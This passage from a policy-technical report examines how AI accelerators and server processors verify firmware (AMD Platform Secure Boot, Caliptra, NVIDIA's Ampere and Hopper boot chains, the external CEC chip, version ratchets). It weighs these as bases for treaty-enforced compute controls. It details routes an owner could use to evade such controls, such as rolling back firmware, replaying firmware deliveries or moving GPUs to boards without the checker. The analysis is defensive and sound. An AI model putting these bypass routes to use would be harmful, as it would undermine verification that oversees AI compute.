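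AMD's Platform Secure Boot goes further in that it permanently ties a processor to a customer. According to Cloudflare's *Anchoring Trust*, AMD's processors contain a small security processor whose boot ROM holds a SHA-384 digest of AMD's root key and verifies a second loader in flash. The system then authenticates the start of the BIOS, the firmware for the main processor cores, before releasing them from reset. It repeats this check at every boot.

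AMD told ServeTheHome, a publication about server hardware, that an OEM can set one-time fuses that bind the processor to the OEM's own signing key. According to the security company IOActive (2024), the fuse fields identify the platform's maker and model, hold revocation and anti-rollback settings, and lock the OEM's key in place. One field stops the processor from booting a BIOS signed with AMD's own root key, so the OEM can exclude AMD entirely at that stage.

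The lock stays with the processor when it is moved to another board. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* reports that a reader bought several Lenovo workstations and found their processors locked to Lenovo platforms. After looking into Dell's use of the feature, ServeTheHome warned that a processor with these fuses set will probably not work in a new system, which makes used parts harder to resell. This is a drawback for buyers of second-hand servers, but the parties to an agreement would want the lock to stay with the processor, and the checker lacks this property.

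If the OEM has built its BIOS with the feature on, the processor sets its fuses automatically at the first boot, so whoever starts the chip first decides whose key it will accept. IOActive also found that someone can set the fuses to disable the feature permanently. The parties would therefore have to burn their key before delivery or inspect each chip before relying on it. AMD's design also leaves part of the work to the loader in flash. If the loader compares the key with the customer's, AMD could sign a loader that omits the comparison.

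DRIVE and Platform Secure Boot show that a chip can require a second party's approval of its firmware, but neither needs that party, or an external module, every time the chip powers on. The OEM signs an image once, and the chip can run that image for years.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for a root of trust that chip makers build into their own dies. The open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance (2025) publishes the version 2.0 specification, and AMD, Microsoft and NVIDIA contributed to it. It covers data-centre GPUs and other accelerators. Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. The circuit takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre and starts in under 200 milliseconds.

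The group, like Google in its newer Titan designs, prefers an integrated root of trust because attackers can tamper with the connections to a separate chip.

Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from a "vendor", the chip's manufacturer, and an "owner", whoever controls the second key. The parties to an agreement could hold that key instead of the data-centre company that owned the chip. At a cold start, when power first comes on, the boot ROM works as follows.

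1. It computes the digest of the vendor's list of keys in the image and compares it with the digest in the fuses. If they differ, the boot fails.
2. It does the same for the second party's list of keys, if the chip has a digest for that party.
3. It rejects any vendor key that the fuses mark as withdrawn.
4. It verifies both signatures on the firmware's header, which contains the digest of a table of contents.
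5. It checks the table, then each piece of firmware against the digests in the table.
6. It compares the firmware's version with the ratchet, unless a fuse has disabled that check.

These steps meet many of the requirements in the table. The fuses hold digests of key lists, so either party can change its signing key without new fuses. According to the fuse map, which CHIPS Alliance marks as needing an update for version 2.0, the second party's digest can be programmed in the field, so the parties could claim a chip after it left the factory.

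The condition in step 2 is a weakness for this purpose because, if the second digest is missing, the boot ROM takes the second key from the image itself, and anyone can sign with their own key. An outsider can check for this using Caliptra's signed attestation, which includes the digest of the second key and a separate value that shows whether the digest is in fuses. The parties need both, because a chip without the fused digest that is running firmware they approved would report the right key but could later accept a different one.

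Another weakness is that Caliptra gets the second party's digest from a companion controller on the same die, not directly from the fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, this controller reads the non-secret fuses at start-up and writes their contents to Caliptra's registers. If it passes on the wrong digest, Caliptra will enforce that digest. The controller's start-up code therefore has to be as unchangeable as Caliptra's own, and the parties would have to examine both.

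#### Secrets and random numbers

Caliptra also shows how a chip can hold a unique secret safely. The fuses contain a scrambled 512-bit seed. At a cold start, the hardware unscrambles the seed, derives the chip's identity from it and erases the unscrambled copy. The boot ROM can use the derived keys without reading them, and later firmware cannot read the seed. CHIPS Alliance places little value on secrets built identically into every chip, expecting them to be worthless within "a number of quarters". An attacker can extract such a secret by destroying a single chip, whose loss will not raise an alarm.

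The random number source also belongs on the die, because an owner who controlled it could feed the chip the same nonce at each start. Caliptra allows a chip maker to supply random numbers from its own generator, but CHIPS Alliance discourages this in production chips and forbids it in the design's fuller configuration. CHIPS Alliance's boot ROM specification, *Caliptra*, also describes tests of the source. By default, one test fails if the same bit comes up 41 times in a row, which a healthy source would produce roughly once in a trillion bits. If an owner jammed the generator at one value, it would fail this test almost immediately.

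#### Which processors Caliptra covers

Only one of Caliptra's two modes controls the rest of the chip. In the other, passive mode, Caliptra checks its own firmware, then records and reports digests of the other firmware that the chip loads. The chip's own code controls whether that other firmware starts. A missing signature would therefore show up in reports, but it would not stop the accelerator unless its designers had made the rest of the chip wait for it.

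In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the chip's other firmware. It verifies a signed list of that firmware and checks the companion controller's code against the list before signalling that the controller can run. The controller then fetches the remaining firmware and requests authorisation from Caliptra for each piece. CHIPS Alliance requires that no piece run before it is authorised, but each chip maker designs the logic that keeps the other processors from starting early, so a chip could contain a genuine copy of Caliptra and still have a processor that can run unauthorised firmware.

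A ticket check at the point where Caliptra loads its firmware would run when the power came on but not at every restart. After a warm reset, which restarts the chip without cutting its power, Caliptra does not reload its firmware because the verified copy is still in internal memory. When firmware changes while the chip is running, the boot ROM does check both signatures, and it fails if the second party's key differs from the one at power-on.

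#### Firmware from outside the chip

In subsystem mode, a device elsewhere on the board sends Caliptra its firmware in blocks of up to 256 bytes. The module could be that device. But the signatures cover only the firmware and contain no nonce, so an owner could record the delivery during one start, then replace the module with any small controller that replays it.

To close this gap, the boot ROM would have to require a fresh ticket at every start. It already does something similar for authorised debugging, where it sends out the chip's identifier with a 48-byte random number and waits for a token in reply. A version of Caliptra that did this at every start would need new boot ROM code, and therefore a new chip, but most of the parts already exist.

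### Keys that arrive at every power-on

Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, wrote an Open Compute Project specification for transferring chips from one owner to another. Its "volatile" option is close to an external module that holds the keys to boot. An external root of trust sends the chip the owner's public key after every power cycle, and the chip loses the key when the power goes off.

A chip that has received no key returns to a default state and checks firmware with the manufacturer's keys. Unplugging the external module therefore removes the owner's restriction on firmware but leaves the chip working. Hillier and Zhang recommend this default for owners who use attestation to keep a chip out of service until it has the right key. A cloud company can do that with its own servers, but treaty partners cannot do it in a data centre run by the party they want to restrain. They would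 need the opposite default, in which a chip without a key does nothing.

A "locked" option keeps the key through power cycles, and the chip then requires a signature from a separate locking key to release it. The manufacturer can override the lock when it repairs a chip, and may, but need not, let owners disable the override. A change of ownership also resets the minimum firmware version to the manufacturer's baseline. Under an agreement, both provisions would let someone undo the parties' control through an ordinary service procedure.

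The locked option reduces the number of fuses needed to record the owner's key. A SHA-384 digest of a key takes 384 fuses, which may be more than an accelerator can spare. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes a method that combines the chip's unique secret with a small set of fuses and needs only one fuse bit for each change of state. The chip can keep the record of the owner's key in ordinary storage, protected by a key derived from the secret and the fuses. Burning another fuse changes the derived key, so the old record no longer works.

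In CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format*, a chip is locked when an odd number of fuses are burned and unlocked when the number is even. Replacing the owner's key burns two fuses, so the chip stays locked. Locking a chip and then replacing the key ten times would use 21 fuses, compared with 4,224 for eleven separate digests. The parties could therefore change their key several times during an agreement. However, the boot code must support this method from the start, and the owner must not be able to access the unique secret.

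### Which arrangements could work on chips already made

A board maker could fit a checker to accelerators that are already in use, though it would control only the boards. The signer, however, depends on the chip's boot ROM. If the boot ROM accepts anything the manufacturer signs, a ticket check can exist only in firmware, as in Petrie's licensing design. A firmware update could add the check within months, provided the chip has a ratchet, an identity number and a random source that the firmware can access. The restriction would last only while no other image that the boot ROM accepts was available. That might be good enough if the manufacturer sides with the treaty partner, but it would be weak if the manufacturer answers to the restrained state.

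A chip with an unused slot for a second key offers a better option, even if its boot ROM doesn't support tickets. The parties would burn the digest of their joint key into the slot. The manufacturer would write firmware that requests a ticket from the module at every start, and the parties would inspect that firmware and sign it alongside the manufacturer. From then on, the boot ROM would reject any firmware without the parties' signature, including all earlier releases and anything new that the manufacturer signed alone.

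The ticket check would still be in replaceable code, but nobody could replace that code without the parties' consent, and the dependence argument requires only that. The parties would have to find any way around the check before they signed, because a flawed image would stay usable until someone raised the ratchet. The data-centre company would also lose the slot for its own key. Hillier and Zhang mention that a third signature may be necessary when several parties want control, but they leave it out of their current specification.

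The decryptor is the hardest part to retrofit. Every past firmware release for a chip already on sale is a signed image that the chip can run without the module. Encrypting new releases achieves little unless the chip can be made to reject the old ones.

Some of the necessary mechanisms already exist. coreboot's *AMD Platform Security Processor (PSP) Firmware Integration Guide* lists a wrapped key that AMD's security processor needs to decrypt encrypted firmware. But that key is stored with the other firmware files, so the chip needs nothing from an external device. With a second-key slot, the parties could approve a small unencrypted loader that fetched the content key from the module and decrypted the rest. The loader would also need a unique secret that later firmware could not read. If the die has neither the slot nor the protected secret, a new chip is required.

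Petrie expects that manufacturers could release accelerators with stronger, hardware-based licensing in two to four years. Caliptra's size suggests that silicon area is not the main obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI laboratories that want better hardware security to approach accelerator makers before a chip's architecture is settled, because customers cannot influence it afterwards. Governments that want a second-key slot or a ticket check in the boot ROM would face the same deadline.

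## How do today's accelerators check their firmware?

Accelerators already in data centres have missed that deadline, so they have only the checks their makers built in. Outsiders know most about NVIDIA's chips, because the driver on the host computer performs part of the start-up sequence. Open-source drivers must perform those steps correctly, so the Linux kernel's developers have written them down, using public drivers and documents. They describe one sequence for Ampere (the generation that includes the A100) and a simpler one for Hopper (which includes the H100) and its successor, Blackwell.

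### Ampere

Many of the small processors inside an NVIDIA GPU are Falcons, simple cores that handle security, initialization and power management. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how they load code. Each has its own instruction and data memories inside the chip, and a copying engine that fetches code from outside. The two most important Falcons at start-up are the GPU System Processor (GSP) and SEC2, a security engine.

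Falcon code runs at one of three privilege levels. "Heavy-secure" code can access almost everything on the chip, and the Falcon's own boot ROM verifies its signature before it runs. "Light-secure" and "non-secure" code have fewer privileges, and a Falcon can load them only with the help of a processor already running heavy-secure code. The host computer can load a heavy-secure image onto a Falcon, but normally not a light-secure one. All the less privileged code therefore depends on a heavy-secure image that a boot ROM has verified.

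The same page and the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* together give this sequence for an Ampere GPU:

1. After a reset, a program called FWSEC runs on the GSP at the heavy-secure level. It comes from the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up image, which sits in flash on the board.
2. FWSEC loads the program that sets up memory timings, power and clocks onto the power-management processor, at the light-secure level. When that program has finished, FWSEC clears the GPU's memory.
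3. The driver loads on the host computer and runs FWSEC again, this time with a command that sets aside a protected region of memory. From then on, only heavy-secure code can access that region.
4. The driver gives SEC2 a program called Booter. SEC2's boot ROM verifies the signature, and SEC2 runs Booter at the heavy-secure level.
5. Booter verifies GSP-RM, the large program that manages the GPU's resources, and starts it on the GSP at the light-secure level.

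The FWSEC image carries 384-byte (3,072-bit) RSA signatures. One image can hold several signatures, but they probably correspond to different versions rather than to independent cosigners, because the image's header has a field for signature versions.

Older chips checked firmware differently. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), traces the company's firmware protection back to "AES authentication" in the V100, two generations before the A100. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the key that checks a file can also approve one. All V100s that accept the same file would need the same secret key, so anyone who extracted it from one chip could approve firmware for the others.

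Nertney also says that NVIDIA encrypted the firmware of the T4, a later chip, to make it harder for attackers to search for flaws. T4 boards start without outside help, so the chip must already hold the decryption key. NVIDIA has thus built firmware decryption into the chip, but not a way to supply the key from outside.

#### Where a module could fit on Ampere

Ampere has no single point where a rule about the module would cover everything. The GSP's boot ROM checks FWSEC, and SEC2's boot ROM separately checks Booter. FWSEC looks like the better place for the rule because the memory does not work until the set-up program has run. But other heavy-secure programs have the same broad privileges, and the host computer can submit them at several points.

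During start-up, once GSP-RM is running, SEC2 needs a light-secure program of its own. The host cannot load light-secure code, and neither can GSP-RM, because it runs at the light-secure level itself. NVIDIA's driver therefore supplies a heavy-secure program, which the GSP runs temporarily in place of GSP-RM. That program loads SEC2's code, and the GSP then returns to GSP-RM.

A module requirement inside FWSEC would therefore work only if no other heavy-secure program that NVIDIA has signed for the chip could do FWSEC's job. NVIDIA could check this, but a treaty partner would have to trust NVIDIA or examine every such program.

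### Hopper and Blackwell

Hopper introduced the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a dedicated processor that starts from its own boot ROM as soon as the GPU has power. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes it as the GPU's internal root of trust, which establishes the chain of trust before any other firmware can run. The driver's part shrinks to a single exchange:

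1. The FSP completes its own secure boot, independently of the host computer.
2. The driver waits for a signal that the FSP is ready, then sends it a "Chain of Trust" message. The message gives the location in the host's memory of the next firmware image, called the FMC. It also contains a SHA-384 digest, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature, along with details that the GSP needs in order to start.
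3. The FSP verifies the FMC's signature and starts the FMC.
4. The FMC verifies GSP-RM, loads it and starts it on the GSP.
5. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

SEC2, Booter and the driver's call to FWSEC all drop out of this sequence.

Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University observed much of it on a server with eight H100s (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*). They added their own monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source driver, followed the launch step by step, and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents and white papers. Their account agrees with the kernel developers' on the order of events, and adds that the FMC and GSP-RM usually come bundled with the driver.

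Their work also shows how little NVIDIA has published. NVIDIA's diagrams include the FSP, the GSP and SEC2, but the precise functions of these processors are largely undocumented. According to an NVIDIA talk, the FSP handles attestation, but according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. The two accounts of the start-up even have different expansions of FMC. The kernel developers use "Falcon Microcontroller", while Gu and colleagues use "First Mutable Code", meaning the first replaceable code on the GSP. Gu and colleagues are concerned with outsiders who attack a customer's data. They consider it unimportant for that purpose which processor does what, because all of them are inside the trusted boundary. It matters a great deal for a module, because the parties have to know which processor to guard.

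#### What the FSP compares the key with

The Chain of Trust message includes the public key that the FSP uses to verify the signature. As the OpenTitan example showed, a key that arrives with an image proves nothing unless the chip compares it with something it already holds. The kernel documentation mentions only that the FSP verifies the signature against the key and digest it received. According to Nertney, NVIDIA writes and signs all firmware that runs on the GPU, and the GPU verifies this before running it. The FSP must therefore have some reference for NVIDIA's key, but none of these documents gives its location, which could be the boot ROM, fuses or the FSP's own replaceable firmware.

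The location affects whether the parties' key could also be added to finished chips, and whether NVIDIA could later remove it. NVIDIA could state the location in one sentence, and it would be among the first things for treaty negotiators to ask.

The FSP probably handles the message in firmware, since it finishes its own secure boot before it accepts commands. If so, that firmware would be the natural place to add a ticket check to an H100, with the driver carrying the nonce and the ticket between the FSP and the module. In both accounts, the current message contains no nonce. Like any check in replaceable code, this one would fail if the owner had an FSP image that passes secure boot but lacks the check.

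#### Firmware that never passes through flash

On an H100, the pieces of firmware take different routes to the chip.

| Firmware | Route to the GPU | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| FSP firmware | Flash on the board | External root of trust, if fitted, and the FSP's boot ROM |
| FMC | Driver, through the host's memory | FSP |
| GSP-RM | Driver, through the host's memory | FMC |

A checker on the flash wires can read only the FSP's firmware. It could stop the GPU from starting, because nothing else runs until the FSP has booted. But it could not control which version of GSP-RM the owner runs, because the host loads that file from its disk with the driver. If the parties wanted GSP-RM to enforce a limit on the chip's use, they would need the FSP or the FMC to accept only the right version.

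#### Other ways in

A rule in the FSP does little if the GPU has another way to start. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver suggesting that, from Blackwell onwards, SEC2 can also initialize the GSP, much as the FSP does. This may be harmless, because the FSP may still have to boot before SEC2 can do anything. But the kernel documentation describes Hopper and Blackwell as having no SEC2 stage. Until NVIDIA explains the discrepancy, a module scheme for Blackwell would have to cover both processors.

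The host's direct access to the chip is harder to rule out. The host computer can read and write many of the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that configure the hardware, through a 16-megabyte window. Gu and colleagues read the whole window on an H100, four bytes at a time. In normal operation, about 333,000 of the 4.2 million reads (7.94 per cent) returned a non-zero value, and about 80 per cent returned errors. In confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the server's operator, only 1,042 reads returned a non-zero value.

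Reading a register does not show what writing to it would do, and most of these locations probably have nothing to do with start-up. But no public document explains what each one does, so an outsider cannot rule out that one of them offers a way around the FSP. Confidential-computing mode narrows the problem sharply, but the host's operator, the party an agreement is meant to restrain, chooses whether to switch it on.

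The same difficulty affects the FSP's settings. The kernel documentation describes a protocol that lets software read and change the chip's configuration without a firmware update, including its confidential-computing mode, memory error correction and links to other GPUs. Each setting has a current value and a stored value that takes effect at the next start. A "module required" setting would fit into this system, but it would need to be backed by a fuse, because it would be worthless if the owner could change it through the same protocol.

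#### Identity

The H100 does have one of the features that section 3 listed as hard to add later. According to Nertney, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each chip, keeps the matching public key and destroys its own copies of the private one. Gu and colleagues explain that the chip combines the fused secret with digests of its firmware to derive a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Different firmware therefore produces a different signing key. A treaty partner could use the reports to learn which chip produced them and what firmware it has loaded, with a fresh nonce to rule out old reports. However, the requester supplies the nonce, and the GPU starts without waiting for a request.

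### The external root of trust

Many NVIDIA boards have a separate chip that acts before the GPU does. NVIDIA calls it the external root of trust, or the CEC, after the product name of its Microchip controller. It is the existing device most similar to the external module.

An NVIDIA engineer explained the CEC's role on the H100 in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The CEC starts first. It controls the flash on the board, reads and authenticates its contents, and supervises any updates to them. It also authenticates and loads the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's own boot ROM then authenticates again. The CEC can also report on itself and the flash to a management system without involving the host computer.

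Another participant in the thread asked why NVIDIA needed the CEC if the FSP could check its own firmware. The engineer replied that the CEC already controls changes to the flash, so it makes sense for it to control reading and authentication too. He considered the CEC more fundamental because it starts first. For an agreement, the order matters less than which check the owner could remove. The FSP's check would be harder to remove because its boot ROM is inside the chip.

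According to Nertney, another reason for the external chip, which NVIDIA introduced with Ampere, is that it determines whether firmware is still valid. A boot ROM can verify that NVIDIA signed an image, but NVIDIA cannot rewrite the ROM if it later withdraws its approval. NVIDIA can update the external chip's firmware. For example, the NVIDIA (2022) product brief for the H100 PCIe card gives a minimum firmware version for the external chip (the CEC).

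Unlike the module, the CEC enforces NVIDIA's rules, and both checks on an H100 require NVIDIA's approval. Having two checks helps if one has a flaw, but not if the danger is NVIDIA itself or someone who has obtained its signing keys. Google's arrangement with Titan, by contrast, has more than one organisation behind its checks.

Another organisation could not easily take over the CEC's role either. NVIDIA states in documentation last updated in March 2026 that the certificates in all its external roots of trust lead back to an NVIDIA root certificate, and that it does not support attestation certificates from anyone else. Treaty partners who wanted evidence from such a chip would have to rely on NVIDIA to vouch for the chip. To turn the chip into a module, NVIDIA would have to give the parties a key in it and a certificate of their own. Even then, the chip could only perform checks, because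 the GPU would not require its approval.

### The boards that NVIDIA sold without it

A parts shortage created a natural experiment for testing that last point. When NVIDIA ran short of the CEC1712 chip, it began to sell some Ampere boards in two versions, with the chip and without it. NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*, an undated notice to customers, lists the A100 80GB PCIe, A40, A30, A16, A10 and A2. Buyers could tell the two versions apart only by part number. On 17 March 2022, NVIDIA (2021) revised the A100's product brief to reflect the change, adding a table of features for the card's root of trust.

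The boards without the CEC still had secure boot, secure firmware updates and protection against a return to old firmware. Customers could also still block updates from the host computer. They lost three functions:

- attestation of the firmware
- revocation of signing keys
- "out-of-band" firmware updates, which a management system makes without going through the host computer

NVIDIA told customers that the GPU's internal root of trust would be enough for most of them, and advised only those with special regulatory or security needs to review the change.

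The experiment shows that an Ampere GPU can start, and can reject firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, without the external CEC chip. The GPU does the basic check itself, and the CEC adds functions that involve communication or policy changes. A module that only replaced the CEC on such a board would therefore hold no key that the GPU design depends on.

The experiment does not show that a board built with the CEC would start after someone removed the chip. The CEC may control the GPU's access to flash on such a board, so removing it might leave the GPU with no firmware to load. A board designed without the CEC must give the GPU another way to reach its flash, and the notice does not explain how NVIDIA arranged this. NVIDIA may have used a different circuit board or changed a few parts on the same one. It may also have configured the GPUs differently, for example with a fuse that indicates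 whether the board has a CEC.

These possibilities have different consequences for an agreement. If the GPUs are identical, an owner could in principle move one from a board with the CEC to a board without it. The owner would not have to design the new board, because NVIDIA has already sold such boards. If NVIDIA set a fuse in the GPUs meant for CEC boards, those GPUs would depend on the CEC, and the fuse would be a promising base for a module. Treaty partners could find out which is true by testing a few boards of each version or by asking NVIDIA.

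The notice also leaves out many of the chips relevant to an agreement. It covers cards that plug into an ordinary server slot, but not the version of the A100 that NVIDIA sells on larger multi-GPU boards, and it predates the H100. The only hint about the H100 is in the engineer's forum answer, which gave the start-up order as the CEC "if present", then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. The words "if present" suggest that NVIDIA designed the H100 to start with or without the external chip. This is one phrase in an informal reply, but the FSP's ability to authenticate its own firmware also supports that reading.

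Hopper would also lose less than Ampere did, because the H100 has attestation on the die. NVIDIA lists the on-die root of trust and measured boot, in which the chip records digests of what it loads, as new in Hopper, but according to the shortage notice, Ampere GPUs also have an embedded root of trust. The difference is probably that Ampere's boot ROMs could refuse a bad image, while Hopper can also prove to an outsider which image it accepted. NVIDIA has also continued to limit the use of older firmware. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, customers who use NVIDIA's confidential-computing features cannot downgrade certain Hopper systems from firmware 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier.

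### Certification, and what is known about Rubin

Independent evaluation could fill some of these gaps. FIPS 140-3 is a standard for cryptographic products that the United States and Canada use in government purchasing. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, announces in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has passed at Level 2, under certificate 5446. It refers readers to the American standards agency NIST for the product's security policy, where treaty partners could look for details of the H100's keys. The certificate alone is weak evidence for their purpose, because a GPU can have sound cryptography and still accept firmware that ignores an external module.

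NVIDIA has also submitted a cryptographic module for validation from Vera, the general-purpose processor that it pairs with its next-generation Rubin GPUs. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) records that the module joined the queue on 21 August 2026 and entered review on 16 September. The module is Vera's platform security controller, which NVIDIA describes as a security engine embedded in some of its devices. The entry does not cover the Rubin GPU, so it does not show how Rubin starts, whether Rubin keeps the FSP, or whether it has a place for a second party's key.

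### AMD, Google and Huawei

An agreement would have to cover other companies' accelerators as well, and the public evidence on them is much thinner.

The accounts of AMD's Platform Secure Boot and its commitment to Caliptra both concern its server chips. It would be unsafe to assume that AMD's Instinct accelerators use either design without asking the company.

The evidence for Google concerns Titan, a chip outside the accelerator. Titan can guard machine-learning accelerators, so Google's own accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), could have a checker much like NVIDIA's CEC. It is unclear what a TPU would do on a board without Titan. If Google's plans for Caliptra include future TPUs, those could have a second-key slot on the die, but older TPUs would not gain one. Unusually, Google both designs TPUs and runs them in its own data centres, so if an agreement restrained Google, it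 would still control the firmware.

Huawei's Ascend accelerators would be as important to a US–China agreement as NVIDIA's, but the manufacturer would be Chinese and the American side would rely on the module. American negotiators would need facts from Huawei such as which code runs first, where the chip keeps its reference for Huawei's key, and whether the accelerator starts without a companion chip on the board. These facts are only partly public for NVIDIA's H100. Huawei could disclose them, and inspectors could test the last one on sample boards. Both governments would have reason to ask for such tests, since neither could verify the other's chips from published documents alone.

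## Can the chip go back to older firmware that does not need the module?

If the module requirement arrives as a firmware update, it works only if the chip then refuses every earlier release, since those releases also have the manufacturer's signature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls protection against a return to old firmware "a critical component" of any firmware-based rule that changes over time.

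### Why an old signature stays valid

The check Verify(vendor public key, H(*m*), *s*) uses a key, a digest and a signature that don't change over time, so a file that passed in 2024 will still pass in 2034, even if the manufacturer has since found a serious flaw in it. NVIDIA's *Ratcheting*, which describes how the company's vehicle computers start up, gives this as the reason for a separate version check.

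An expiry date in the signed file would not solve the problem, because the chip would need a clock that the owner could not set back. The manufacturer could withdraw the signing key if the chip has fuses for that purpose. But unlike a ratchet, this blocks every file signed with that key, so the manufacturer first has to re-sign the good ones with another key.

### How the ratchet works

The manufacturer writes a version number into the signed part of each firmware file, so anyone who edits the number invalidates the signature. The chip keeps its own number, the ratchet, in fuses, and compares the two at start-up. NVIDIA applies these rules:

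- If the file's number is lower than the ratchet, the chip stops the boot and starts a recovery procedure.
- If the numbers are equal, the file runs.
- If the file's number is higher, the file runs, and NVIDIA recommends raising the ratchet.

Under the last rule, a chip can run new firmware without advancing its ratchet. The older files still work until something burns the fuses.

Suppose version 7 of an accelerator's firmware runs without the module, while versions 8 and 9 require it. Version 9 has a flaw that lets the owner skip the requirement, and version 10 fixes the flaw.

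| Ratchet | Version 7 | Version 8 | Version 9 (flawed) | Version 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Runs without the module | Needs the module | Owner can avoid the module | Needs the module |
| 8 | Does not run | Needs the module | Owner can avoid the module | Needs the module |
| 9 | Does not run | Does not run | Owner can avoid the module | Needs the module |
| 10 | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run | Needs the module |

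When the owner installs version 8, the ratchet is still at 7. The accelerator requests its ticket from the module, so an inspector who looked only at the running firmware would find nothing wrong. But the owner can still go back to version 7, which does not need the module, until the ratchet rises to 8. After that, version 7 will never run on that chip again.

If version 9 proves faulty, the ratchet has to rise to 10, because the chip accepts any file whose number equals or exceeds the ratchet. This also blocks version 8, which was sound, because a ratchet only sets a minimum. A ratchet also cannot block a later version that the manufacturer signs without the module requirement.

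### Who raises the ratchet

For his licensing scheme, Petrie proposes that the manufacturer raise the ratchet in the factory before it sells new chips. Owners of existing chips would raise it when they first install the new firmware, then prove the new value by attestation. If a chip's attestation report does not include the ratchet value, he suggests adding it.

He also warns that a single faulty release can remain usable indefinitely on chips whose last update came before it, even if they have never run it. In the example, an accelerator that has run version 8 since the spring, with its ratchet at 8, will accept the faulty version 9 whenever its owner installs it. The risk ends only when that chip's ratchet reaches 10.

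Owners normally want the flaw repaired because it puts them at risk, but an owner bound by an agreement may prefer to keep it. As soon as version 10 is available, the parties can have the module stop signing tickets for versions 8 and 9. Owners who still depend on the module then have to update, but an owner who can exploit version 9 no longer needs tickets.

The parties would therefore want every ratchet at 10 before the flaw became widely known. They would need the manufacturer's cooperation, since Petrie and Aarne expect firmware changes to need substantial help from the chip's designers. Whoever finds the flaw would also have to report it privately. Petrie proposes paying researchers to report flaws this way and testing each release thoroughly before it goes out.

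NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2021) disclosed a flaw in signed microcode, a form of firmware, on one of the chip's internal controllers. A user with elevated privileges could exploit the flaw to generate "valid microcode" of their own. It affected the Maxwell, Pascal, Volta and Turing generations of GPUs and several of NVIDIA's Tegra processors. NIST's *CVE-2021-23201 Detail* (2021), the US government's record of the flaw, lists leaked information, corrupted data and loss of service as possible results.

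Attackers needed administrator rights on the host computer, which makes the flaw less useful to outsiders, but an accelerator's owner already has those rights. Ampere products were not affected, which suggests that NVIDIA had fixed the problem in its newer chips. The notice still matters for an agreement because it shows that a flaw in approved code can let someone run code that the manufacturer never approved.

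A ratchet protects better against such files if the chip checks the version before the file runs, which NVIDIA calls a loader-enforced check. In a self-enforced check, the file starts and then compares its own version number with the ratchet, so the chip relies on old and possibly flawed code to stop itself. On the vehicle chips, the boot ROM checks the first replaceable stage, which then checks itself. The firmware for the Falcons, the small security processors also found in NVIDIA's GPUs, checks itself, and NVIDIA lists its loader-enforced check as "to be determined". A module requirement would need the loader-enforced check, since version 7 may not check itself.

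### Chips that never take the update

The ratchet does not advance on an accelerator that sits in a warehouse or whose owner declines the update. Owners who are willing to update can also fall behind. In *Firmware update on H100 GPU*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, two customers noticed that their H100s had old firmware only because they wanted to use confidential computing, which required a newer version. One of them got the update from its vendor.

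Petrie suggests similar incentives for chips already sold. Where governments cannot order an update, they could make it a condition of favourable treatment under American export controls for future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These measures might persuade a company that expects to buy more chips, but they would have little effect on a state that had built up a stockpile before signing.

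A stockpile would stay useful for years because new accelerators replace old ones slowly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes building thousands of small locks into each new chip, also notes this slow turnover. If manufacturers had delivered a million accelerators and 2 per cent were never confirmed to have a raised ratchet, 20,000 could still be running version 7.

Updating a stored chip can also take several steps. The server maker Supermicro tells customers whose H100 boards have firmware older than release 1.1.2 to install that release before any later one. Under an agreement, a stored accelerator might likewise first need a release that predates the module requirement. Inspectors would have to permit that installation and then confirm that the ratchet had risen past that release.

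### Several ratchets on one chip

A chip can have more than one ratchet. NVIDIA's vehicle chips have separate fuse fields for several pieces of firmware, including one for each of three auxiliary processors. Raising one field does not affect the others. NVIDIA's GPUs seem to work similarly. In the Linux driver source published by Radix Linux, the header of each signed firmware image lists the processors that can run it and includes an identifier that the driver uses to find the fuse register for checking the signature's version.

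On Ampere GPUs, FWSEC is the first program to run. Requiring the module in FWSEC doesn't work if another program with the same privileges, including an old version the chip still accepts, can do FWSEC's job. For example, raising FWSEC's ratchet to 8 achieves nothing if the other program's ratchet is still at 7 and its version 7 can set up the memory. The parties would have to set a required ratchet for every such program.

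Hopper's simpler chain raises a similar problem. A ratchet on the firmware of the FSP, the chip's security processor, would not stop an owner from pairing that firmware with an old version of the next firmware in the chain, the FMC. The start-up message described in the Linux kernel documentation has no separate field for a version number, so the FSP would have to read the number from the signed FMC file. An old FMC could not bypass a module requirement in the FSP, but it might load an old version of GSP-RM that lacks a limit on the chip's use.

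### A ratchet outside the die

Petrie concludes from NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL that the chip has the security features he rates as highly important. The brief lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation" as features of the CEC, the external chip that checks the GPU's firmware. Petrie reasons that rollback protection needs secure memory to store the minimum allowed firmware version. He is probably right, but that memory could be in the CEC rather than the GPU.

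If the ratchet belongs to the board, a GPU moved to another board would be subject to whatever minimum firmware version that board enforced. But at least some NVIDIA GPUs seem to have their own ratchet, because the Ampere boards that NVIDIA sold without the CEC kept their rollback protection. NVIDIA could say whether the same is true of the H100.

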